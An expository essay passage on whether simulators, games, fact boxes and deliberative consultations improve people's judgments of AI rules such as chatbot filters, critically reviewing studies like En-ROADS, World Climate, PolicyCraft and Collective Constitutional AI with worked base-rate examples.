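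Even a random sample can become unrepresentative as players quit. Suppose 1,000 people start a game, and half favor a strict rule. Of the 500 supporters, 400 finish. The 500 opponents find the game preachy, and only 200 finish. If nobody changes their mind, support among those who finish is 400 out of 600, or 67%, and the game appears to have persuaded people. To avoid this error, researchers should ask everyone for an opinion before play, try to reach those who quit, and compare everyone assigned to the game with everyone assigned to something else, whether or not they finished.

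Demanding games can lose data in other ways. Weidinger and colleagues excluded people who got a comprehension question wrong, which removed 13% of the sample in the second study and 21% in the third, where the test was longer. In the third study, they also had to leave 421 of the remaining 707 players out of the analysis of who kept their principle, because these players had harvested so much or so little that their rank in the group no longer matched their field. A player who harvested clumsily on a rich field could come last and reasonably feel like the one who needed help.

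### A disaster game and its model

Players' choices could also be used to check a simulation. *Foundations of GAM Research* (Szczepanska, 2023) lists this among the reasons for combining games with agent-based models. If real people in a game behave as the simulated ones do, the model becomes more credible.

Amakama, Duserre and colleagues tried it with an agent-based model of the response to an explosion at an oil and gas site. The model compares a policy of taking every patient to the regional hospital with one that also lets ambulances use a mobile field hospital. The researchers turned it into a tabletop role-playing game, in which a team of doctors and a team of master's students worked through 18 emergency tasks as dispatchers, triage nurses and surgeons. The table shows the average number of deaths.

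| | Regional hospital only | With field hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-based model (720 runs) | 23.2 | 19.8 |
| Role-playing game (18 runs) | 8.9 | 6.1 |

The field hospital saved about three lives per run in both, but the game had far fewer deaths and its results varied much less. Amakama and colleagues call this partial validation and concede that the statistical differences are clear. They suggest that the players may have made better decisions than expected, and that the game may be a best case.

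The scoring suggests another explanation. The researchers estimated deaths from how fast the team decided, without simulating the patients: up to five deaths if it took two minutes or less, five to ten if it took up to four minutes, and ten or more if it took longer. A team that always decided within four minutes could never lose more than ten patients, however poor its decisions were. The scoring chart also treats the two policies the same, so the field hospital apparently came out ahead because teams decided faster when they had it. The mechanism in the model is different, because travel and treatment take time there. With only two policies to rank, the game and the model also had an even chance of agreeing by luck.

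Agreement on the ranking and disagreement on the number of deaths are therefore both weak evidence about whether the model is right. Amakama and colleagues recommend a comparison with real data where any exist. A game about a chatbot's rule could have the same problem. A modeler might measure how often players reword a refused question and have the simulated users reword theirs at the same rate, but a player has nothing else to do, while a nurse on a night shift may give up after one try. The chatbot company could find the real rate by counting retries in its own logs.

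## What controlled studies show about using a simulator

To find out whether a simulator improves people's judgment of an AI rule, researchers could randomly assign half of a group of volunteers to use a simulator and half to take a vignette survey about the same rule, then apply the five tests to both groups. If the simulator group did better, it would be unclear whether seeing the totals or moving the controls had helped, since the vignette group did neither. Researchers could distinguish the two by adding a third group that read the same totals in a printed table. If that group did as well as the simulator group, a company could use a table instead of building a simulator.

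Researchers have tested simulators that teach people about climate policy, AI and the risks of drugs. The comparison groups saw a picture, a text or a table, or in some cases nothing. None of these studies compares a simulator with vignettes about an AI rule, so they mostly help to show what a simulator's interactive controls add.

### Eight minutes with En-ROADS

En-ROADS is a free online simulator of the world's climate up to 2100. Users can change almost 30 settings, such as the price of carbon emissions, and immediately see the effect on emissions, temperature and sea level. Most research on it has involved long group role-plays. Landmann, Ziegler and Gaschler (2024), in *Simulating climate policies influences how laypersons evaluate the effectiveness of climate protection*, tested the simulator without a role-play. They recruited 271 students at a German distance-learning university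 and analyzed the answers of 249, after excluding people who said they had not taken part seriously or who withdrew their data.

The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. Three groups used En-ROADS for eight minutes and tried to limit warming to 1.5°C. One explored freely, another also received information about the settings, and the third followed step-by-step advice. The fourth group spent the eight minutes studying two screenshots, one with the default settings and one with settings that meet the target. This comparison is demanding because the screenshots showed a solution that the free explorers had to find for themselves.

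Afterward, everyone rated how strongly nine factors affect climate change. Compared with the screenshot group, simulator users gave lower ratings to taxes on fossil fuels, subsidies for renewable energy, and energy efficiency in transport and in buildings. They gave higher ratings to a carbon price, a breakthrough in zero-carbon energy, and economic and population growth. Landmann and colleagues suggest that users came to favor broader measures after seeing how little any single narrow one does.

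The evidence for each of these changes is weak. Seven of the nine comparisons had p-values below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. But a standard correction for running nine tests lowers the threshold to about 0.0056, and none of the comparisons met it; the smallest p-value was 0.007. Chance alone would produce, on average, fewer than one p-value below 0.05 in nine tests, so the simulator probably did change some beliefs, but it is unclear which ones.

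The experiment also does not show that the new beliefs were more accurate, and one of them may have been wrong. When participants chose the factor that would matter most by the end of the century, simulator users picked the removal of CO2 from the air more often than the screenshot group did. Landmann and colleagues object that current technology removes very little CO2 and uses a lot of energy. They suspect that users became frustrated with the measures they had tried and put their hopes in something else. The question was about the rest of the century, so these users may still be right. But people could react similarly to a simulation of an AI rule. Someone who finds every setting of a chatbot's filter disappointing might decide that human reviewers are the answer, without having seen how many mistakes reviewers make.

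The largest effect was on confidence. Simulator users agreed more strongly that tools such as En-ROADS help them tell effective climate policies from ineffective ones. The group a person was in accounted for about a fifth of the variation in answers (partial eta squared = 0.20). Confidence was highest among people who explored with extra information. However, the researchers had removed all signs of where the screenshots came from, so the fourth group was rating a tool that most of them had presumably never used. That alone could explain much of the difference.

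This confidence also had no visible effect on how people judged real policies. The four groups gave similar ratings to nine proposals from the 2021 UN climate conference and the German government's coalition agreement. The measure was imperfect, since half of its questions asked whether a proposal was clearly worded, which a climate model can't help anyone decide. The groups also showed no detectable difference in their concern about climate change or their motivation to act. The study could reliably detect only medium or larger effects, so it may have missed small ones.

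### Interactive lessons about AI

*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test with lessons about AI, based on four interactive articles from Google on language models, diversity, fairness and the assumptions built into datasets. In the article on datasets, readers change how categories are defined and see how an AI system's classifications change. Of the 605 American participants, 200 used an interactive article, 201 read the same explanations as a PDF, and 204 received no lesson.

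All participants answered questions about realistic scenarios before and after. In one scenario, a company screens résumés with an AI system trained on ten years of past applications. They had to identify the main problem and choose suitable remedies.

On the topic of datasets, the interactive group's improvement is weak evidence that the lessons worked, because people who received no lesson improved nearly as much. The interactive group's average score rose by 0.14, from 0.53 to 0.67 out of 1, while the no-lesson group's rose by 0.12, from 0.46 to 0.58. The no-lesson group may have improved because the first round gave them practice or because the later questions were easier.

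After adjusting for starting scores, the PDF group's final score across all four topics was 0.01 below the interactive group's, and the score of the group without a lesson was 0.04 below the interactive group's. Neither difference was statistically significant. Interactivity also had no significant effect on how much people thought they knew about AI.

On questions about topics it hadn't studied, the interactive group scored 0.14 higher than the group without a lesson, after adjustment for how well people did on their own topic. But it scored only 0.06 higher than the PDF group, a difference that could easily be chance. These results support the conclusion that a lesson can help people think about related problems, and that a PDF may do this about as well as an interactive simulation. That is weaker than the "compelling evidence" for interactive simulations that Zhao and colleagues say they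 have.

The number of clicks and other actions also poorly predicted how much people learned, although it was related to learning on some topics. Time spent moving sliders is therefore not a reliable sign that users understand a company's rule. The study measured knowledge immediately after the lesson and did not measure which rules people would support.

### What two thousand climate negotiators learned

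World Climate, the role-play about international emissions cuts, takes much longer than either of these experiments. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) covers 39 sessions in eight countries, with 2,042 participants. Sessions lasted one and a half to three hours. Players formed six delegations, and a facilitator entered their pledges into a climate simulator called C-ROADS. According to the researchers, the first round of pledges always falls short of keeping warming below 2°C. Players are often surprised, ask why, and negotiate again.

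The answer usually involves accumulation. People emit about twice as much CO2 as the land and oceans absorb, so it builds up in the air like water in a bathtub whose faucet runs twice as fast as its drain. Turning the faucet down a little only makes the tub fill more slowly. A backlog of chatbot appeals also keeps growing until new appeals fall to the number reviewers can handle.

After the game, 50% of participants answered a question about accumulation correctly, up from 33%. The share who knew that human activity causes climate change rose from 74% to 85%. Urgency, hope and the intention to act also increased, though by less than half a standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another.

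The study had no comparison group, and the AI lessons show how misleading a gain can be without one. Only 42% of participants provided a usable pair of surveys. Simple practice seems less likely to explain the gain on accumulation, because even highly educated adults find accumulation difficult. But facilitators often explained the bathtub to the players, and a ten-minute talk might have taught them as much. Rooney-Varga and colleagues suggest comparing the game with more traditional teaching.

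They also report that people who started with the least urgency gained the most, while those who started with the most gained nothing. They attribute this to a ceiling, since people who are already very worried can't become much more so. But some of this pattern would appear even if the game affected everyone equally, because people whose first score is unusually high or low, partly by chance, tend to score closer to the average the next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

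On a scale from 0 to 1, urgency rose by 0.10 in the lowest third and fell by 0.01 in the highest. The figures would be the same if everyone had gained 0.045 and both groups had also drifted 0.055 toward the average. The actual overall gain was about 0.05. The game may still have worked best for people who cared least, but this comparison doesn't show that.

Two more recent studies combine workshops with En-ROADS. In *Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action*, Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues (2025) report that gains in knowledge and engagement lasted six months among 1,246 participants, and that the workshop led to real-world action. According to Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025), the participants themselves attributed these actions to the simulation. People already inclined to act might have done so anyway and credited the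 workshop. Climate Interactive helped develop En-ROADS, and its executive director is one of the researchers.

*Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers* (Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues, 2026) surveyed leaders in government, business and nonprofits before and after a workshop and followed up with interviews. MIT Sloan, the simulator's other developer, reports that most participants thought its interactive features helped them learn more than passive methods would have. This is the participants' impression, and the results from the German students who used screenshots show why a measured comparison is needed. The abstracts of the 2025 and 2026 studies describe changes over time and mention no control group.

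### Greater urgency, greater knowledge and the intention to act

The 2018 study also used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how one change was related to another with the rest held constant. When a participant's sense of urgency rose by one standard deviation more than other people's, their intention to act typically rose by 0.34 standard deviations more. For hope, the figure was 0.19. Gains in knowledge had no significant direct relationship with the intention to act.

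Rooney-Varga and colleagues take this as evidence against the "information deficit" theory, which holds that people fail to act on climate change because they lack facts. But knowledge may matter indirectly. People who learned more about the effects of climate change tended to feel more urgency, with a coefficient of 0.28. If learning about floods alarms people and alarm makes them want to act, an analysis that holds alarm constant won't detect this effect. Multiplying 0.28 by 0.34 gives a small indirect relationship of about 0.10. The analysis also can't establish causation, because deciding to act may itself make people feel more urgency.

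Landmann and colleagues found no detectable effect on concern or motivation when people used En-ROADS alone. The German students had only eight minutes with it, and the comparison group had also just spent eight minutes on climate policy. Either could explain the result, so the study doesn't establish that the emotional effect comes from the role-play and that the simulator only provides facts.

Games can affect emotions. *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* compared a choose-your-own-story game about the climate with a placebo game. In its British study, 72.4% of people who played the climate game imagined their future selves, compared with 49% of the placebo group. The climate game's players also felt more empathy, sadness, guilt and anxiety. A placebo game is fairly easy to arrange, so studies of the long role-plays could probably use one too.

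The five tests leave out the intention to act because people can feel strongly about a bad rule. Suppose a simulation of the chatbot filter shows a news report about a poisoning every time a malicious request gets through. Users might demand the strict setting without noticing that it blocks nearly 50,000 harmless requests. Researchers can check for this by looking at who switched to the strict setting. If it was mainly people whose quiz answers improved, they probably learned something, but if it was mainly people who became more alarmed, the news report probably persuaded them.

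### A change of worldview

World Climate may also affect people's broader political values. Rooney-Varga, Rath and colleagues surveyed 2,080 participants in 41 American sessions for *Building consensus for ambitious climate action through the World Climate Simulation*. They placed people on a scale between "individualist-hierarchs", who value individual freedom, competition and clear social hierarchies, and "communitarian-egalitarians", who value interdependence and equal status across gender, age and ethnicity.

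After the game, people who had started on the individualist side moved toward the communitarian side by 0.3 standard deviations (N = 594), which is usually considered a small effect. People who had started on the communitarian side did not move significantly.

Of the 1,101 participants whose worldviews the researchers classified before and after, 109 crossed from the individualist side to the communitarian one and 88 crossed the other way. The net change is 21 people, or 2%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Regression to the mean could also explain part of the average shift, since the researchers selected people who started on one side. However, regression should also have pulled the communitarians toward the middle, and they barely moved. Some of the shift may therefore be real, but the study had no control group to confirm it.

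The shift, if it is real, could be learning rather than persuasion. Players see that no delegation can keep warming below 2°C by itself, so someone who had thought that voluntary action by a few countries would be enough has a good reason to value cooperation more. Opponents of government regulation clearly learned some facts in the 2018 study. The share who knew that people cause climate change rose from 65% to 83%, and the share who understood accumulation rose from 31% to 53%.

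But a climate model provides no evidence about whether society needs clear hierarchies or whether men and women should have equal status. If people's answers to those questions changed too, something other than the simulator's output must have changed them. Players had just spent up to three hours working toward a common goal, with a facilitator who plainly hoped they would reach it. They may have wanted to agree with their new teammates or to give the answer that seemed expected.

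The World Climate scenario also favors cooperative values, because players succeed by cooperating. Players might become more individualistic in a scenario where the talks collapse and a private company invents cheap clean energy. Researchers could randomly assign people to the two versions. If each group moved toward the values its scenario rewarded, the shift would be weak evidence of what people learn from climate science.

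Rooney-Varga and colleagues present the shift as good news because it could help reduce polarization, and people who want more action on climate change may well agree. But a similar shift would be a problem for a company that wants to know what the public thinks of its AI rule. If people played regulators in a simulation of AI policy and left with more faith in government, the company would be measuring opinions that its own simulation had helped create. It would need to know whether the computed consequences or the role of regulator had changed those opinions.

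### Drawing outcomes one at a time

Simulators can also present a probability as a series of events. *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2011) reports an experiment in which participants worked on seven well-known probability problems, with and without a tool that let them draw simulated outcomes one at a time. Even people with little statistical training answered accurately after using it. A second experiment, on interpreting a statistical analysis of investments, had a similar result. Hogarth and Soyer (2015) recommended that forecasters give decision makers such simulations, arguing that people are good at estimating how often something happens if they get plenty of unbiased feedback.

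In the filter example, each click could draw one blocked request at random and reveal whether it was malicious. This would work well if malicious requests were common. If they made up a tenth of all requests, two-thirds of the blocked ones would be malicious, and 30 draws would give most users a fairly good idea of that proportion.

It would work badly at the original base rate of one in 10,000, where only 90 of the 50,085 blocked requests are malicious. The chance that 100 draws include none of them is:

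(1 − 90 / 50,085)^100 ≈ 0.84

About five in six users would therefore never see a malicious request, and might conclude that the filter doesn't catch any. Even after 1,000 draws, about one in six users wouldn't have seen one. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* similarly warns that personal experience can mislead people about rare risks. For rules meant to prevent rare harm, users also need to see the counts.

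A simulation is also less likely to outperform a clear description than a confusing one. *Educating Pharmacists on the Risks of Strong Opioids* randomly assigned 300 pharmacists to an interactive simulation or a fact box, a short summary of a treatment's benefits and harms. Both improved the pharmacists' estimates, but those who read the fact box were accurate more often.

*Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats* compared a fact box with a simulation among 300 general practitioners. The two worked about equally well. For the risk of misuse or addiction, 44.7% gave a correct estimate after the fact box and 47.3% after the simulation. With either format, fewer than half of the doctors answered correctly on each of the six outcomes. Members of the public who use a simulator once may do no better, so a designer should check their understanding.

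Interactive graphics can do harm. In *Cool but Counterproductive*, people imagined having thyroid cancer and considered two equally effective treatments with different risks of side effects. The interactive version of the risk information backfired. The title of a later review states its conclusion: *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*. A company should try a well-designed table before it builds a simulator to explain one or two numbers.

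### How the evidence scores on the five tests

The table applies the five tests to these studies.

| Test of a better judgment | Evidence on simulators |
|---|---|
| Informed | Moderate evidence of learning, but no reliable advantage over a good text or table |
| Consistent | None: the studies did not measure it |
| Stable over time | Weak: climate knowledge and engagement lasted six months, but nobody tracked opinions on a rule |
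| Unmoved by irrelevant design changes | Very little: in the En-ROADS experiment, different instructions left usability ratings about the same, but confidence was highest in one group |
| Endorsed by people who live under the rule | None: no participant lived under a rule chosen with a simulator |

Static materials did well in these trials partly because they contained much the same information as the simulators. A vignette survey usually contains no totals, so a simulator or a printed table might easily beat it on the first test. A simulator's controls should matter more when a rule has many settings that affect one another, because no table can list every combination. The trials on drug risks did not test that situation, and the En-ROADS experiment tested it for only eight minutes.

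Consistency would be the easiest gap to fill, because researchers can measure it in a single session. If a simulator reduced the share of inconsistent laypeople from the 43% in the Covid-19 study to 33%, an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 370 people in each group whose favorite policy determined the choice. Comparing three groups, given vignettes, a table or a simulator, would require about 1,100 such people, roughly half as many as took part in the 2018 study of World Climate.

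## What discussion adds to seeing the consequences

People who use a table or a simulator usually judge the rule by themselves. In deliberation, they receive information, hear opposing reasons in a structured discussion and then give a considered view. Someone who learns that the invented chatbot filter blocks 49,995 harmless requests may wonder where the designer got a base rate of one in 10,000, and an expert can say how uncertain that number is. A nurse whose question about an overdose was among those blocked can describe the harm the refusal did, which the total doesn't show. Participants also have to defend their choices. A person who wants the strict setting may realize, when asked why, that they were thinking of one poisoning they had read about.

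Discussion can also bring up a consequence that nobody put into the model. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, describe a small focus group with teachers in Kolkata, India, who had ChatGPT write quiz questions. The researchers expected the teachers to object to culturally foreign examples, such as a sentence about a quick brown fox, but they didn't mind. One teacher worried instead that if teachers across the country used ChatGPT, the quizzes would become so similar that students could predict the questions. No single quiz would reveal this aggregate consequence, and a simulator built on the researchers' expectations would have counted foreign examples and missed it. The group was informal and came from personal contacts, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

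### Three ways to organize it

A deliberative poll begins with a survey of people chosen to represent the public. They then read briefing materials that outsiders have checked for balance, discuss them in small groups and put questions to a panel of experts. Finally, they answer the survey again. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports on a deliberative poll about chatbots, run with Meta, that surveyed 1,545 people in four countries before and after they deliberated.

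Some polls add a control group that doesn't deliberate, to show how much opinion would have changed anyway. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one such poll, held in October 2025, on Colorado's law about AI systems that make decisions about people. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. For the 52 Colorado participants, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. A control group can't show which part of the event changed participants' opinions, because they get the reading, the experts and the discussion together.

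Polis, an online tool, can handle far more people. Participants write short statements, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. They don't reply to one another, so it is more a map of opinion than a conversation. The software places people who vote alike close together and sorts them into groups. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used Polis to collect principles for a chatbot and found two groups. They ranked statements by a score called group-aware consensus:

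score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. The exercise had two groups, with 708 and 386 members. If, hypothetically, 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about 76% of all participants would agree, but the statement would score only 0.38 and fail. A statement that 86% of each group supported would score 0.74 and pass. No statement can pass if less than 72% of either group agrees, so the smaller group can block a statement even when most participants support it.

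*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right because of the veto. But the veto protects a minority only if its members vote alike often enough for the software to treat them as a group. People with a rare disability who are scattered across both groups could lose every vote that matters to them.

In PolicyCraft, the system in which students wrote course policies on AI, a group drafts a rule, tests it on cases and revises it. An organizer supplies a few initial rules and cases. Anyone can then attach a new case to a rule, and must say whether the rule as written allows it and whether it should. Others vote on whether the rule should allow the case. If the majority's answer conflicts with the rule, the system shows a warning. Whoever then edits the rule must check the new wording against the rule's other cases before submitting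 it. At the end, everyone votes on the rules.

In one example from Kuo and colleagues, a rule let students brainstorm project ideas with AI, but only if the ideas ultimately came from the students. A participant added a case in which a student takes an idea from an AI tool, researches it extensively and modifies it. All seven voters would have allowed this, but the rule didn't, so a student revised the rule to permit AI ideas that students improve or research thoroughly. The warnings are meant to address inconsistency between people's judgments of cases and their judgments of rules. But they compare the rule with the majority's vote, so an individual member can remain as inconsistent as before.

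### How PolicyCraft did in a controlled test

Kuo and colleagues tested PolicyCraft for three days in two university classes with 68 students. They randomly divided each class into two groups. One used PolicyCraft, and the other used a version that let students write, edit and discuss rules but had no features for cases and no AI assistants. The researchers counted a rule as having majority support if its upvotes exceeded its downvotes by more than half the number of students in the group.

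| | Class 1, PolicyCraft | Class 1, comparison | Class 2, PolicyCraft | Class 2, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 22 | 12 | 14 |
| Rules in the final vote | 19 | 31 | 11 | 19 |
| Rules with majority support | 14 (74%) | 7 (23%) | 8 (73%) | 7 (37%) |
| Average disagreement (0 = unanimous, 1 = even split) | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The percentages make the second class's result look stronger than it was. Its two groups finished with nearly the same number of well-supported rules, 8 and 7, and the percentages differ because the comparison group wrote more rules that failed. The first class provides stronger evidence. But the two classes had only four groups in all, and students within a group influence one another, so one persuasive student could account for part of a gap. The AI assistants may also have helped with the wording.

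The cases seem to have mattered. PolicyCraft users found it easier to understand why people agreed or disagreed, and 32% of their edits and new rules responded to a case someone else had raised, compared with 19% in the other groups.

Students from outside the classes, who didn't know which system had produced which rules, saw no significant difference in quality. Some preferred the PolicyCraft rules because they were clearer about what was allowed, while others found them too long to keep track of. The benefit may therefore be limited to the people who took part, which is a serious problem for a chatbot company because nearly all of its users would be outsiders.

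PolicyCraft displays the votes on each case but not how common the case is. A company could add an estimate of how many conversations a month resemble the case. A group might then discuss a case that affects 30,000 people before one that affects 30.

### What participants saw in consultations on AI

Judging by the organizers' accounts, none of the main consultations on AI behavior showed participants the aggregate consequences of a rule. In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, participants voted on one-sentence principles. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The first model showed less bias than the second on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and math. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of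 refusing.

The public's principles thus seem to have affected what the model refused, but nobody had told the participants how many refusals to expect. After training both models, the researchers could have run them on the same 100,000 requests, shown participants how many each refused, and held a second vote.

OpenAI paid ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Moats and Ganguly consider almost all of the projects variations on Polis. Many teams displayed the share of participants who supported each statement, which aggregates opinions rather than consequences. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), one team's process produced guidelines that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccine information. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to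 the next. This suggests that the results may not be stable, unless people changed their minds because they had learned something.

In a later exercise, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries worked alone, ranking four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explaining their rankings. OpenAI then inferred proposed rules from these case judgments. An AI model that ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec agreed with participants about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that training on human preferences had probably influenced how this model interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may not come from the Spec's text.

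OpenAI also acknowledges that participants judged behavior without weighing tradeoffs, such as allowing erotica without considering children's safety. Staff considered large-scale effects in a later internal review, where they asked whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. The company adopted some proposals and set others aside, but did not take the final versions back to the participants or ask them whether the risk of manipulation would change their minds.

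The most recent large exercise had more discussion. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India met online for a deliberative poll on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash as partners. Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but were more open to these uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries wanted agents adapted to their culture, and would rather tell the agent what they wanted than have it guess from their location or language.

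Seeing totals could have helped participants discuss the approval rule. Suppose an agent makes 50 payments a month for each of a million users and gets one in 1,000 wrong (invented figures). If every payment needs approval, users must check 50 million payments a month to catch at most 50,000 mistakes, and they may stop looking closely after approving hundreds of correct ones. Participants might still want the rule, perhaps only for payments above a certain amount. This problem could have come up in the forum's briefings, with its experts or in small groups, but Stanford's account mentions no tool that would let participants try different cutoffs.

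### Hearing the people behind the numbers

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to separating the effect of a display from the effect of the people it represents, though both used totals of support for a policy rather than totals of its effects.

Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, asked 44 university students to draft policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should prefer domestic job applicants. After each draft, a language model predicted how strongly each person in a group interviewed earlier would support it. One group of students saw only the distribution of predicted support, while the other could also click on a person and hear 60 to 90 seconds of their interview.

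Students who heard the voices rated their understanding of others higher (5.60 compared with 4.72). Their drafts also acknowledged opposing views more, averaging 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31, but were not significantly more specific or better justified. Both groups reached about 70% to 75% predicted support. In interviews, some students who saw only the numbers said they had gotten there by making their drafts vaguer, and one compared the task to being a data analyst. A $50 bonus for the best-supported proposals gave both groups a reason to do this, but the voices apparently gave students something else to think about. The study is small, and someone who has just heard an objection can mention it without giving it any weight.

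In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied losers' consent, which is accepting a decision as legitimate even though it went against you. They had 181 Americans vote on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and told every participant that each decision had gone against their vote. About half first saw a chart of where other people stood and listened to some of them describe their experiences. Independently of this, about half had done a 45-minute interview with an AI system about their lives and views.

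Among people who had not been interviewed, the chart and voices raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of it by 0.77, but had no detectable effect on support for the policies. Among people who had been interviewed, trust rose by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and were more disappointed by the loss. If so, the people who contribute most to a consultation may find its result hardest to accept.

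There are three reasons to be cautious about the gain in trust. People who saw no chart got only the result of the vote and a brief justification, so almost any further explanation might have helped. The researchers also selected the profiles so that each participant saw a majority against their own position on the higher minimum wage. This was a sensible way to make everyone lose the vote, but it means that the display increased trust in a majority the researchers had arranged. A company could arrange a majority in the same way to build trust in an unpopular rule. Finally, participants did not have to live under the decisions, which is a requirement of the fifth test of a better judgment.

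### Separating discussion from simulation

Fulay and colleagues' design, in which researchers vary two things independently, would also work for a simulator and a discussion. One group would read about an AI rule and its totals, a second would use a simulator, a third would read and then discuss, and a fourth would use the simulator and then discuss. Suppose their average quiz scores are 50, 60, 58 and 75 (invented figures). The simulator alone adds 10 points and discussion alone adds 8, which would give 68 if the two simply added up. The remaining 7 points come from the combination:

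75 − 60 − 58 + 50 = 7

Perhaps group members used the simulator to check one another's claims. A study with only the first and fourth groups would show a 25-point gain, but not how much each factor contributed to it.

Participants who don't have a discussion should spend the same amount of time writing down the reasons for their judgments. This is the human version of the sealed monologues that Jang and colleagues used for AI agents. If writing changes people's judgments as much as discussion does, the benefit comes from having to give reasons rather than from hearing other people's. The quiz also matters because people's impressions of how much they learned are unreliable. In the losers' consent experiment, people who took the AI interview reported learning more about the topic, although the interview only asked for their own views.

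Discussion makes such experiments expensive. Ten people who have talked to one another provide less information than ten strangers, because their answers are no longer independent. The standard correction multiplies the necessary sample by:

1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the size of each discussion group and r is the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. With groups of ten and an r of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. If an experiment on consistency needs 370 people in each condition when everyone works alone, it would need about 700 people, or 70 groups, in each discussion condition.

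A cheaper option is to survey the same people after each stage. South Korea did this with its panel on two nuclear reactors. Overall support for resuming construction barely changed between the survey after the information stage and the one after the discussion, though individual members' views may have shifted in opposite directions. This method also can't show what effect discussion would have had without the information first.

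### Confident speakers and narrow agendas

Moats and Ganguly argue that no form of participation is neutral, and that focus groups and citizens' assemblies favor people who speak loudly or take part often. If an engineer talks over a nurse, the group may know less about the rule's downsides than its members did separately. Simply writing more can bring influence, as when AI representatives that wrote longer messages won budgets closer to what their clients wanted.

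Polis avoids this by letting people vote without speaking, but it loses the questions and answers that make discussion useful. One of OpenAI's ten teams instead held video calls for groups of three or four, with an AI facilitator. Small groups give each person more time to speak, although one confident speaker can still dominate. Private surveys before and after the discussion let people disagree without saying so aloud. Researchers can also record speaking time and check whether groups moved toward the opinion of whoever talked most. If they did and their quiz scores did not improve, they were probably persuaded by that person's confidence.

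The organizers can also narrow the agenda before anyone speaks. Most of the OpenAI teams asked for general principles on which people could agree, which leaves out fears, experiences and lasting disagreements. In the Anthropic experiment, moderators cut 1,127 statements to 275. Most of their reasons were unobjectionable, such as duplication or nonsense. But they also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because a chatbot has no means of reporting anything and training on a principle wouldn't provide one. This makes sense for a list of training principles, but it discards a request that the company could have considered in some other way. It would be better to publish such requests on a separate list.

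Looking for agreement has a similar drawback. One of the OpenAI teams found that every session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions. Majority voting produced outcomes that these people strongly opposed. Another team, Recursive Public, mapped statements by theme so that disagreements stayed visible. Its members see such a map as the start of a negotiation rather than a result. A company still has to choose one rule, but it can publish the objections alongside it.

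Moats and Ganguly also cite the view that a non-binding consultation is merely "market research". Members of one team replied that handing over full control has pitfalls too, since people can't be expected to know a lot about both AI and government. As a middle course, the company could commit in advance to answering each recommendation publicly and giving the numbers behind any refusal.

Adding a simulator can narrow the agenda further, because a group given three sliders will tend to discuss only what those sliders control. It can help if participants first list the effects they care about, as the Kolkata teachers did when asked what problems ChatGPT might cause. They can then open the simulator and see which of those effects it leaves out.

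## How the design of a simulation can steer its users

The designer of a simulation decides which rules users can try, which effects they see and how the simulated people behave. Any of these decisions can change which AI rule looks best, even when the designer isn't trying to influence anyone.

### Two honest models of one rule

Suppose a chatbot receives a million questions a month about opening locks without a key (all figures in this example are invented). Most come from people who have locked themselves out, and some from burglars. The company can have the chatbot answer all of these questions or refuse them all. Two analysts each build a model of the choice. They agree to count refusing a harmless person as 1 point of harm and answering a burglar as 200. To estimate the share of burglars, both read the same random sample of 2,000 conversations.

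The first analyst counts only people who reveal that they plan to break in, and finds 2, or 0.1%. The second also counts people who ask how to avoid leaving traces, and finds 40, or 2%. Both definitions are reasonable, but the first misses most burglars, since few announce their plans, and the second can include tenants who are only worried about scratching the door.

The two models differ only in the figure each analyst chose. With the first analyst's figure, answering loses 200,000 points a month and refusing loses 999,000, so the chatbot should answer. With the second analyst's figure, answering loses 4 million points and refusing loses 980,000, so it should refuse.

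The two rules do equal harm when one person in 201, or about 0.5%, is a burglar. Reading more conversations probably wouldn't settle which rule is better. Allowing for sampling error, the first analyst's share could be as high as about 0.4% and the second's as low as about 1.4%, so the first stays below 0.5% and the second above it. The analysts disagree about who counts as a burglar, and a participant who sees only one of the models can't know that.

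### Behavior, outcomes, time and the menu

A designer can also reverse the second analyst's result without changing the share of burglars. The designer could assume that four out of five refused burglars find the instructions elsewhere, or could count emergencies separately, such as a parent locked out with a toddler inside.

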